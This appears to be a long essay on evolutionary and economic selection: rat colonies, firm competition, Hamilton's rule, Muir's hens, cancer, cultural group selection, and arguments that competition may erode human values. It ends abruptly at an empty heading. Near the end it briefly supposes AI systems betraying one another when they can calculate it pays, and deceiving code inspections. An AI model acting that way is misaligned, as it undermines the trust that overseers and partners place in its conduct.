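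If rats meet at random and a share x of them groom, a groomer averages 3x − 1 and a rat that doesn't groom averages 3x. The gap is always 1 unit, or 2% of fitness, so grooming disappears along the same curve as art and also takes about 460 generations. But average fitness now falls. With 1 as the fitness of a rat that neither makes art nor has any dealings with groomers:

| Share of rats with the trait | Average fitness if the trait is art | Average fitness if the trait is grooming |
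|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.980 | 1.040 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 1.020 |
| 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Price equation shows where the difference comes from if z is fitness itself. *The Price Equation Program* shows that selection's direct effect on average fitness equals the variance in fitness, which can't be negative. When half the rats have the trait, this effect raises average fitness by about 0.01% per generation in both examples. But in the grooming example, every rat also loses about 0.03% because it is now less likely to meet a groomer, so average fitness falls by 0.02% overall.

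To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to check whether rats with unchanged habits do worse as the trait becomes rarer around them. Counting artists or groomers wouldn't be enough. The loss can be much larger than in this example. Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015), in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, note that when defectors use up something that cooperators produce for everyone, the whole population can collapse.

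### Three ways to undercut a garment maker

In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wilberg treats Alexander's garment industry as an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. But whether it is one depends on what the owners are giving up. Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew and costs $30 to make, including $20 in wages, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost.

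Some owners might keep their grandfathers' slow sewing machines out of sentiment, which adds $4 to the cost of each shirt. Rivals with modern machines undercut them, and the price falls to $26. The sentimental owners lose something they liked, but the industry now makes shirts more efficiently.

Other owners might save $4 a shirt by dumping dye into a river that supplies all the factories. Suppose each shirt's dye adds $6 to the factories' combined bill for cleaning their water. If there are many factories, a polluter pays almost none of that $6, so clean firms' costs are always about $4 higher and they eventually close. When everyone dumps dye, a shirt costs $32. This is the fish farm problem, except that bankruptcies spread the pollution even if no owner changes policy.

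Alexander's own example, wages, is harder to classify. If firms that pay workers $16 a shirt replace firms that pay $20, the price falls to $26. Workers lose $4 a shirt, customers gain $4, and owners still break even. Owners who wanted to pay more could have done so if all their rivals had, so the competition is a trap for them and their workers. But whether society is worse off depends partly on whether the customers are richer or poorer than the workers.

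In all three versions, the owners who hold on to something they value go out of business, so their disappearance alone doesn't show that competition has made people worse off overall.

### Selection without intention

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that markets select firms by their actual profits, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would shift there too, although no traveller had changed route.

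He applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he doesn't adjust his workforce in response. They could all be telling the truth. But firms that already use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using fewer workers.

Most economic models assume that firms maximize profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices, as Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Alchian's argument gives limited support to the idea that competition justifies this assumption by eliminating firms that don't maximize profits. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and in his words, "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." Competition can also select only among methods that firms have tried. Alchian compared a firm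 that improves by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound.

Survivors may also just be lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. According to Alchian, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if their heirs kept playing. So a company that has lasted a century isn't necessarily well run.

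### What markets select for

Economists have tested whether markets favour the most efficient firms, but most data show a firm's revenue rather than its physical output. Suppose one bakery makes 110 loaves and sells them at $9 each, while another uses the same resources to make 100 and sells them at $10.50. The second looks more productive because it takes in $1,050 against the first's $990, even though it bakes less bread.

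*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this problem by studying American industries with separate data on quantities and prices. Plants that produced more from the same resources tended to charge lower prices, so revenue understated how efficient they were. Earlier studies had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand, and so underestimated how much each helped a plant survive.

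Efficiency and demand both affected which plants survived, and demand appears to have mattered more. New plants were about as efficient as established ones but had far fewer customers at a given price, and were slow to catch up. Markets therefore select for profitability, which depends on efficiency but also on things like reputation and location. A garment maker who pays well might survive if customers prefer his shirts, or if better pay stops good workers from leaving.

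### Weak selection and poor copying

Markets don't eliminate inefficient firms quickly enough to make the firms in an industry about equally efficient. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Syverson reports that an American factory near the top of its industry typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one.

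Selection between firms can also be very slow. If firms that pay well grow 2% a year more slowly than their rivals, their share of the industry takes about 460 years to fall from 99% to 1%. Few industries stay recognizable for that long, and an owner can cut wages in an afternoon. So if average pay in an industry falls sharply within a few years and few firms close, incentives are a much more likely cause than selection. But the two often work together, because an owner who sees generous rivals go bankrupt has a reason to cut wages.

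Firms also copy each other badly. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profits to natural selection. But an animal inherits its parents' genes with very few errors, whereas an owner copying a successful rival has to guess which of the rival's habits made it successful.

Luck makes it harder to guess which policies work. Suppose a good policy adds 2% a year to a firm's growth, but growth also varies randomly by about 20% from year to year. After ten years, a firm with the policy would be ahead of an otherwise identical rival only about 59% of the time, so an owner who copied the larger firm would often copy the wrong one. Alchian points out that a firm that imitates a rival imperfectly may also stumble on a better method.

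Even simple improvements may not spread. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to large textile firms near Mumbai. The advice covered standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock, and raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Many owners hadn't known about these practices or had doubted that they would help. Competition hadn't forced firms to adopt them, partly because tariffs limited competition from imports. Well-managed firms also found it hard to grow, since owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family to run a new factory.

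### When selection changes what people want

Incentives can make people act against their values. An owner who cuts wages because he fears bankruptcy may still wish he could pay more, and he might raise them again if the pressure eased. Selection can instead replace people with others who have different values. If the owner goes bankrupt and one who never cared about wages takes over his customers, easing the pressure won't bring higher wages back.

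This may happen in science. Fog notes that scientists rarely abandon an old theory for a radically new one. Instead, a new group forms around the new theory and competes with supporters of the old one. Methods could change in the same way. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) simulated laboratories that publish more when they take less care, and whose students found laboratories with similar methods. Care declined and false findings multiplied, although the model included no deliberate cheating. A simulation can't show how much of this has happened in real science, where researchers also cut corners because they need jobs.

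In one reply to Alexander, his imagined country of electric shocks lasts long enough for its people to evolve. Those who tolerate the shocks well do better than those who don't, and anyone who forgets or refuses to shock themselves is killed. Eventually, people want their daily shocks much as they want food. They no longer see their country as a dystopia, and they would pity a society like ours for having lost something so valuable.

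A critic objected that selection would stop much earlier. Once people can endure the shocks well enough to obey, enjoying them brings no further advantage, so they would go on suffering. Animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years and still feel a great deal of pain. The reply was that people who can barely endure the shocks will sometimes break down and be killed, so there is still some pressure to mind them less, though the shocks would probably still hurt.

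Both are partly right, because the pressure gets weaker as people adapt. Suppose 5% of those who hate the shocks break down and are killed before having children, while people who enjoy them never do. If 1% of the population enjoys the shocks at first, that share would reach 99% in about 180 generations, or 4,600 years. But if only 0.1% of those who hate the shocks break down, it would take about 230,000 years, far longer than any government has lasted.

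Learned values could change much sooner. Genes pass only from parents to children, but as Fog points out, people can pick up ideas from anyone they communicate with. Parents in the shock country would have good reason to teach their children that the shocks were a noble tradition, and children who believed it would be less likely to rebel.

The reply also suggests that Moloch isn't really an enemy, since competition and survival shaped our values and will shape whatever replaces them. Other readers rejected this, arguing that a person who values art or freedom from pain has no reason to give it up just because their distant descendants might feel differently. For genetic evolution to change these values, many people who hold them would also have to die childless.

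## Selection between groups and the evolution of cooperation

Rats that groom their companions die out if every rat is equally likely to meet a groomer. Groomers can do better if rats live in separate groups, because a group with many groomers grows faster. Selection then acts both between individuals within each group and between groups, which biologists call multilevel selection.

Suppose 200 rats live in two colonies of 100. In one colony 90 rats groom, and in the other 10 do. A rat that doesn't groom leaves 1 + 2p descendants on average, where p is the share of groomers in its colony. A groomer in the same colony leaves 0.2 fewer.

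| | Groomers | Other rats | Share of groomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colony | 90 → 234 | 10 → 28 | 90% → 89% |
| Second colony | 10 → 10 | 90 → 108 | 10% → 8% |
| Both together | 100 → 244 | 100 → 136 | 50% → 64% |

The groomers' share falls within each colony but rises overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because the first colony grows to 262 rats and the second to only 118. In the Price equation, the difference in growth between the colonies adds about 15 percentage points to the groomers' share, and selection within the colonies subtracts about 1.

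### Why the gain fades

If the colonies stay separate and food never runs out, the groomers' share of all rats peaks at about 85% after five generations. By then 98% of the rats live in the first colony, so its faster growth can barely raise the groomers' overall share, while their share within it keeps falling. Their overall share is back to 50% after about 26 generations and down to 10% after about 42.

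If each colony had only enough food for 100 rats, the groomers wouldn't gain even at first. The first colony's faster growth couldn't take it past 100 rats, and the groomers' overall share would fall to 49% in one generation.

Mixing all the rats and dividing them evenly doesn't help the groomers either. Two new colonies with 64% groomers each would grow equally fast, and the overall share of groomers would fall to 62%. But if the new colonies had 94% and 34%, the share would rise to 70%. Cooperators therefore keep gaining only if new groups keep forming with different mixes and the groups with more cooperators have room to grow.

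Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced this effect in bacteria. They engineered one strain of *E. coli* to make a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in any cell it reaches, and another strain that benefits from the molecule without making it. They then grew the two strains together in an antibiotic, mixing them in different proportions. The producers' share didn't rise in any of the mixed cultures, but their share of all the cultures pooled together rose by about 10 percentage points.

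The researchers then started hundreds of cultures from very few cells each, so that the mixes differed by chance. When cultures start from two cells of an evenly mixed stock, a quarter of them contain only producers, whereas with 100 cells nearly all are between 40% and 60% producers. Over repeated rounds of growing, pooling and diluting, producers rose from 10% of the population to over 95%. The researchers had to stop each round before the slower cultures caught up in size, because producers would gain nothing if every culture reached the same size, just as the groomers gain nothing when every colony stops at 100.

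How often this happens in nature is less clear. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* cites a study of another bacterium that found no such effect in small colonies that nobody had arranged. New groups can form naturally when a population crashes. In the model from *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, cheaters multiply until the population collapses, the few survivors form groups that differ by chance, and the all-cooperator groups regrow fastest. Then new cheaters invade and the cycle repeats.

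### Cooperators who meet cooperators

The two colonies help groomers because groomers mostly live with other groomers. The average groomer's colony is 82% groomers, while the average non-groomer's colony is only 18%. The difference, 0.64, is a measure of assortment, the degree to which cooperators meet other cooperators more often than chance would give. If r is assortment, b the benefit of cooperation and c its cost to the cooperator, cooperators outbreed defectors when

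r × b > c.

Here c is 0.2, and b is 2 because a rat surrounded by groomers has 2 more descendants than a rat surrounded by non-groomers. The left side is 1.28, which exceeds c by 1.08, the difference between the 2.44 descendants of an average groomer and the 1.36 of an average non-groomer. Groomers would break even at an r of 0.1, which corresponds to colonies of about 66% and 34% groomers.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, r is the chance that two relatives share a gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for siblings and 1/8 for cousins. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had earlier made the same point by joking that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

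In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue that kinship is just one source of assortment. They imagine bacteria with two genes, A and B, each of which makes its carrier help its partner. An experimenter always pairs an A carrier with a B carrier, and pairs the unhelpful bacteria with one another. Both genes spread, although no A carrier ever helps another A carrier. Each gene can spread as long as its carriers receive enough help, whoever provides it.

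*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a condition for each of five routes to cooperation. The last column applies these conditions to the earlier grooming example, in which the companion gains three times what the groomer loses.

| Route | Cooperation can evolve if | When the benefit is three times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | r > c/b | Siblings qualify, cousins don't |
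| Repeated meetings | chance of meeting again > c/b | The chance must be above 1/3 |
| Reputation | chance of knowing the other's reputation > c/b | The chance must be above 1/3 |
| Networks | b/c > k, the average number of neighbours | Rats must have fewer than three neighbours |
| Competing groups | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | With groups of 10, there must be more than five |

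### Neighbours and chosen partners

Networks help cooperation evolve because cooperators form clusters. Suppose rats live in a ring of burrows, and each groomer grooms both its neighbours, raising the fitness of each by 3 and lowering its own by 1. When a rat dies, a pup from next door takes over its burrow, and the fitter neighbour is more likely to be the pup's parent.

A row of groomers tends to grow where it meets a row of non-groomers, because when an individual at the edge dies, its groomer neighbour has a higher payoff than its non-groomer neighbour. If the last groomer dies, those payoffs are 4 and 3. If the first non-groomer dies, they are 1 and 0.

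This depends on how rats take over burrows. If rats bred first and their pups then pushed out a neighbour, groomers with 1 would compete at the edge against non-groomers with 3, and the groomers would lose. Keeping cooperators together isn't enough if they compete mainly with neighbouring defectors.

Cooperation can evolve without animals staying near their relatives if they can leave bad partners. Suppose groomers abandon companions who don't groom back, so they meet other groomers 60% of the time, while non-groomers meet groomers only 20% of the time. Then r, the difference between these rates, is 0.4, and groomers have an average payoff of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for non-groomers. Partner choice works less well if searching takes a lot of time or energy, or if defectors are hard to recognise.

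Fletcher and Doebeli also see repeated play as assortment. A player who cooperates only with those who cooperated last time receives more cooperation than one who always defects, even if the two meet the same people.

### How many groups it takes

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) gives the condition for cooperation to evolve when groups compete. In the model, individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, and the offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it may split in two, and another group then dies out to make room. Groups of cooperators grow faster, so they split more often.

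Large groups make this much harder. If the benefit is three times the cost, selection favors cooperation only when there are more than five groups of 10 or more than 50 groups of 100. The formula assumes that fitness differences are small and that groups rarely split. Migration makes the condition stricter, because defectors can move into groups of cooperators. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* adds that selection between groups works best when members are close relatives and whole groups die out. Many biologists think such conditions are rare in nature.

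### Breeding peaceful hens

A farmer can create those conditions on purpose. Hens in crowded cages may peck one another to death, and the most aggressive hens may have the best chance of surviving. Breeding from them can make the next generation worse.

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) explains that a breeder should add a hen's effect on her cage-mates to her effect on herself. Suppose a hen's genes add 20 eggs a year to her own total but take 5 from each of her eight cage-mates. She looks like the best layer, but her genes lower the cage's total by 20 eggs a year.

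In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began an experiment that avoided this problem (*Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, 1996). He kept each family of hens together in a cage and either bred from the whole family or rejected it. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens living alone. Annual egg production per hen rose from 91 to 237. The hens lived about twice as long during the year of the test and laid about a third more eggs per day.

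Supporters of group selection often cite this result. Muir's 1996 comparison was with an unselected line, although Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* says that he also bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Experiments with quail provide better evidence that choosing the best individuals can backfire. According to Ellen and colleagues, Muir found that selecting the heaviest birds from groups of 16 unrelated quail slightly reduced weight in later generations.

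The hens in each cage were relatives, so the experiment doesn't show that selection between groups works without kinship. Ellen and colleagues say that such selection is efficient only if group members are related closely enough. If unrelated hens share a cage, breeders may reject a peaceful hen or choose a violent one because of her cage-mates.

People can respond to group rewards without any breeding. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* recommends such rewards for scientists, whose careers depend mostly on individual achievements. If funders rewarded teams, scientists would have more reason to help colleagues. That would be an incentive effect, whereas Muir's hens became peaceful because the families of aggressive hens left no descendants.

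### Cancer and the body's defences

A body is a group of cells, and cancer develops when selection within the group gets out of control. A cell that ignores signals to stop dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours. Those descendants usually die with the patient, but a few cancers can spread to new hosts. One that dogs pass on during mating has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years.

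Selection between bodies has produced strong defences. Nearly all animals start life as a single cell, so the cells in each body begin as almost perfect genetic copies, and their relatedness, r, is close to 1. Most animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in life, so a mutant skin cell can take over a patch of skin but can't pass its mutation on to the animal's offspring.

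Other defences work inside the body. Genes such as TP53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it kill itself. Most human cells can divide only a limited number of times. The lining of the gut replaces itself every few days, so many mutant cells fall off before they do harm. The immune system kills some of those that remain.

Elephants seem to die of cancer less often than people do, although large animals would get far more cancer than small ones if every cell were equally likely to turn cancerous. Part of the reason may be that elephants have about 20 copies of the gene TP53, while humans have one from each parent. Defences against cancer weaken with age, and selection does little to prevent this because older animals have already had most of their offspring.

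Tumours rely on some cooperation, since their cells release growth factors that neighbouring cells use. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* examines which of Nowak's five mechanisms might explain this cooperation. Kinship is an obvious candidate, because neighbouring tumour cells often descend from the same recent mutant.

### Competition between cultures

Human groups constantly exchange members, which makes them genetically similar. They can stay culturally different because newcomers learn local customs and people punish those who break them. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) estimated that differences between neighbouring countries account for about 8% of the variation in people's stated values and beliefs, but only about 0.5% of their genetic variation. Selection between groups therefore has much more cultural than genetic variation to act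 on.

Richerson, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others argue that this explains why people cooperate in such large numbers. In their theory of cultural group selection, customs spread when they help a society conquer its neighbours, attract migrants or inspire imitation. Some customs can also spread because the people who hold them become more numerous, as when farming peoples displaced foragers.

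Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea to test whether groups die out often enough for selection between groups to spread useful customs. Between 2% and 31% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region, usually because the survivors scattered and joined other groups. They estimated that at those rates a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals, which is fast enough to help explain the rise of large societies but too slow to explain changes within a lifetime.

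The historian Peter Turchin and colleagues (2013) simulated the growth of states across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Societies in the simulation needed costly institutions to hold large populations together, and these institutions survived mainly where war was intense. War was most intense near the steppe, where horse-based warfare began. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where large states appeared. This fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it can't prove that war favours these institutions, because the researchers built that assumption into the model.

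Henrich and colleagues (2010) also found that people in 15 societies made fairer offers to strangers in experiments if they bought more of their food in markets or belonged to a world religion. This fits the theory, but people might learn fairness by trading, without any competition between societies.

### Is group selection a separate explanation?

In the early 1960s, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding to protect their group's food supply. George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that animals that bred freely would take over such a group from within, and most biologists came to agree. Modern multilevel selection theory incorporates this objection by including both the losses cooperators suffer within groups and the gains cooperative groups make over other groups.

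Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner (2008) argue in *Social Semantics* that even the modern version adds little, because it is mathematically the same as kin selection, kin selection is easier to use, and talking about groups has caused a lot of confusion. They are right about the mathematics in the example of the two colonies. Hamilton's rule compares the average groomer with the average non-groomer, while the Price equation compares the colonies and then the groomers and non-groomers within each, but both give a final share of 64%.

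Fletcher and Doebeli reply that both theories are ways of counting descendants, so neither is the real cause. The cause is whatever brings cooperators together, such as staying near home or choosing partners. They also use their example with genes A and B to reject the claim that costly altruism can evolve only by helping relatives.

Most researchers take a position in between. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent. Twelve concluded without qualification that they are, and three concluded that they are not. The other 53 concluded that it depends on the case, or that models with the same mathematics can still explain different things. One author classified all the studies, so the exact numbers may not be reliable, but outright rejection of equivalence is clearly rare.

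In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different objection, arguing that the success of societies barely resembles natural selection because leaders design new institutions on purpose and successful societies grow instead of producing many copies of themselves. He also thinks that people cooperate mainly because they benefit from a good reputation or fear punishment. Soldiers who die for their country, for example, have often been conscripted or misled.

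Pinker's point about design isn't decisive, because selection can act on designed institutions as well as on those that arose by accident. His point about copies is stronger, since an empire that absorbs its neighbours leaves fewer societies for selection to act on.

His explanation of why people cooperate may also be compatible with cultural group selection. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any custom, including useless or harmful ones. Alexander's country of electric shocks is an extreme case. Reputation and punishment can explain why people obey their society's rules, but they don't explain why so many surviving rules are useful, which competition between societies might. Such competition can also work more easily here than in the rat colonies, because people who break an enforced rule do worse than those who obey it, so selection within the group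 helps maintain the custom.

### War and the whole world

A group can also win by harming its rivals. Suppose the colony with 90 groomers raids the other colony and halves the number of descendants the other colony's rats leave. The groomers' overall share then rises to 74%, compared with 64% without the raid, but the two colonies end up with 321 rats instead of 380. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) found in simulations that generosity within a group and hostility to outsiders could evolve together through war, although neither was likely to evolve alone. Competition between groups can therefore end a trap within groups but create one between them, because groups whose members cooperate well are more dangerous enemies.

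Selection between groups also can't protect something that the whole world shares. Suppose the benefits of grooming spread evenly over both colonies. Every non-groomer then leaves 2 descendants and every groomer 1.8, so the groomers' share falls from 50% to 47%. Living together no longer helps the groomers, because the other colony benefits just as much from their work.

The ozone layer is a good of this kind. A country that stops using ozone-depleting chemicals gets no more protection than one at the same latitude that keeps using them. Protecting the ozone layer doesn't make a country outgrow the others, and there is no second Earth with a healthier atmosphere to replace this one if it fails.

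## Whether long-run competition removes everything people value

Alexander's largest claim is that competition will eventually remove everything people value, including art, love and perhaps consciousness, unless someone brings it under control. Selection can remove a trait that hinders survival or reproduction, as it removes art in the island of rats example, but it is much less certain that it would remove everything else people value.

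### From small sacrifices to total loss

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the claim as a description of today's world, but he sets out the reasoning behind it. Competitors who trade something they value for power tend to beat those who don't, and they multiply. For now there is enough wealth for both kinds to survive. But eventually technology stops improving and the competitors use up the surplus, so anyone who still spends time on art is displaced. A community can't escape by keeping to itself, because it is still part of a country and a planet where the competition continues.

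Things can also disappear even if nobody dislikes them. Suppose a factory owner cares only about producing as much steel as possible. She doesn't dislike gardens, but a garden takes up land that could hold a furnace, so she will eventually build on it. Anything else that uses resources without helping to make steel is also at risk.

This explains how competition could destroy many things people value. To explain how it could destroy everything they value, the argument also needs the premise that value is fragile, meaning that losing one essential part of what people care about makes the rest worthless. The premise is plausible for consciousness, because a world without it would contain nobody to enjoy anything else. It is less plausible for gardens, because a world without them would be worse but could still have friendship and music.

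### Minds that stop enjoying themselves

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways in which evolution could produce ever more intelligent and complex beings whose lives have little or no value. He presented them as possibilities rather than predictions, to show that past progress is a poor reason to expect more of it.

The first scenario begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Uploads copy themselves and buy mental skills from specialists. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic, then its own writing, and finally pays a decision-making program to manage its life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose to those that don't. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom wouldn't mind machines replacing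 biological humans if the machines were conscious.

This could happen only if mental skills work better when separated. Bostrom admits they might not, because a mathematics program might have to fit one language program so closely that whole, human-like minds would remain the most efficient. But human minds evolved in brains that can't copy their skills or send signals directly to one another, so he sees no reason to be confident that the same design would be best for software.

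In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do only dull work. People dance, joke and play games because those inclinations helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but the same inclinations might be a handicap in a different economy.

Some pastimes might survive as signals, much like a peacock's tail, which signals health. Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Uploads that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates. They might also prove their abilities by letting an auditor inspect them, rather than by signaling. Some signals are also wasteful. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

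Both scenarios rely mainly on selection, because the hard-working or unconscious types multiply faster than the others. Bostrom also describes an incentive effect. A government that expects to lose to harder-working rivals might cut back on leisure before they overtake it, so the change could come much sooner than through selection alone.

### Copied minds at subsistence wages

The economist Robin Hanson has written about uploads since the 1990s, most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016), and the mechanism he describes is Malthusian. Suppose an upload costs $1 an hour to run and earns $50 an hour. Somebody can make $49 an hour by running another copy, and then another. The copies compete for the same jobs, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware and electricity.

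Human incomes have escaped this for two centuries partly because people have far fewer children than they could support and because each child takes years to grow up. Bostrom thinks neither restraint is permanent. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, have averaged nine children per woman, and a population of uploads might double in a few days.

If uploads doubled in number every week while the economy doubled every month, an average income 100 times subsistence would fall to subsistence in about nine weeks. A government that guaranteed an income to every upload would soon go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't help for long, because even a civilization spreading at the speed of light gains resources more slowly than an exponentially growing population needs them.

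Low wages don't by themselves remove what people value, just as hunger didn't stop the rats from making art. Hanson's uploads work most of the time, but he expects them to keep recognisably human personalities and to have friends. They would lose these only if minds without them earned more and so were copied more. Low wages would then speed up the loss, because an upload that earns barely enough to keep running would fall short if it were even slightly less productive than its rivals.

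People can also get income from property instead of wages. When copies are cheap, land and computers become more valuable, so their owners could live comfortably without working. An owner with expensive hobbies would be safe as long as nobody could take the property away.

### A future that almost no one would have chosen

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Elections and markets don't count if people set them up on purpose. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Jared Diamond called this the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

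An evolutionary future doesn't have to be bad. Many people today would prefer their own lives to a forager's, even though foragers might have rejected the change that made those lives possible. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be, so even if it is likely, it doesn't follow that everything valuable will disappear.

Assadi thinks three things could prevent this outcome. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination between independent parties could do the same. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped competing for the best spots by drawing lots for them and moving along one place each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Third, a strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its rivals without losing control of its own future. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept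 foraging for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Putting these at 70%, 60% and 50% gives a probability of at least 21%. If the three figures were equal, each would have to be about 21% or less for the minimum to fall below 1%. That means being almost 80% sure that strong coordination will develop even without a world government, and almost 80% sure that defence will have a strong advantage even if neither develops. The result is a minimum because a world government might fail to control competition. It also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out first.

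The calculation usefully shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. But it assumes that competition will shape the future unless one of the three conditions stops it, and modern life seems to contradict this. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and wider use might make them more competitive. Religions and constitutions also keep, for centuries, features that don't seem to give them any advantage.

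Assadi thinks the modern world may be a misleading guide to the long run. People now have far more than they need to survive, which may not last if growth ends. Technology also changes so quickly that the institutions best suited to one era don't have time to spread everywhere before the next era begins. If technology stopped changing, they would have that time.

Assadi is also cautious about how far technology will help rivals coordinate. Some AI researchers expect future AI systems to prove their honesty by showing one another their code, but inspecting code can miss deception. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software for checking that countries were dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program would have accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material.

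### How common slack is

Mowshowitz objects that competition doesn't seem to have removed everything it could. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most countries spend only a modest part of their income on their armies, and poor farmers in Malthusian societies still had lives outside work. People in all these cases have slack, meaning spare resources that let them keep something they value even though it makes them less competitive.

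He explains this by pointing out that eliminating slack completely takes perfect competition, which requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. If even one of these is missing, sellers may be able to charge more than their costs and do as they like with the difference. He also thinks that giving up slack rarely makes anyone more efficient and that people usually do it to impress others who have given up theirs, though he admits he hasn't yet justified this.

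*Perfect Competition*, the next post in his series, adds that a society without slack tends to collapse. People with nothing to spare stop maintaining roads and raising children, and then an unexpected threat destroys the society. But the post overstates its case by claiming that perfect competition leaves producers with no surplus. In standard economics, a baker in a perfectly competitive market earns no more than she could in her next best job, which might still pay well. Wages fall to subsistence only if the workforce keeps growing until they do, as it would if minds could be copied.

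Some of his examples are also less reassuring than they sound. He notes that foragers never fully died out, but they were once all of humanity and are now far less than 1% of it.

Mowshowitz makes a good case against despair about the present, but he concedes most of the long-run argument. He accepts that shocks might stop in a technologically advanced world that had ceased to change, and he calls that a huge problem beyond the scope of his post. He also doesn't expect his reassurances to hold if an AI became powerful enough to pursue a single goal without limit.

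### Plankton and friendship

The AI researcher Beren Millidge questions whether intense competition destroys variety. In a December 2025 talk, he pointed out that thousands of species of plankton live in harsh Malthusian conditions, even though the ocean is much the same everywhere and one perfect species might be expected to replace all the others.

He gives several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. Enemies and parasites gain more by specialising in a very common species, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The hawks in the game of chicken, for example, did well while they were rare but stopped spreading when they reached 40% of the population.

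Another explanation for the plankton is more favorable to Alexander's argument. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson suggested in 1961 that conditions in the water change before any one species has time to eliminate the rest. If he was right, we can learn little from plankton about a world where conditions have stopped changing. However, frequency-dependent selection can preserve variety even in a constant environment.

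But Millidge recognises that variety isn't the same as value, since plankton presumably don't value anything. His more important argument is that competition produced human values. Friends help one another through bad times, curiosity leads animals to discover useful things, and anger discourages cheats. He disagrees that such values depend on slack. When selection is weak, he says, traits drift at random, and most random changes produce nothing anyone would want.

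If competition created friendship, it could create something like it again among competing AI systems. Millidge thinks this would require roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, a memory of who cheated, and limited computing power. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it might not need such rules. AI systems might also be so unequal that the strong don't need the weak, or they might merge instead of cooperating.

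This argument is a good answer to the claim that competition can produce only selfishness, but it doesn't show that the values competition has already produced are safe. Competition can remove a trait it once favored when conditions change, as when the ancestors of whales moved into the sea and their descendants lost their legs. One reply to Millidge adds that machines could cooperate with one another without including humans, or without being conscious. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, but a world that contained only companies would have no conscious beings in it.

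### Values that cost nothing until the end

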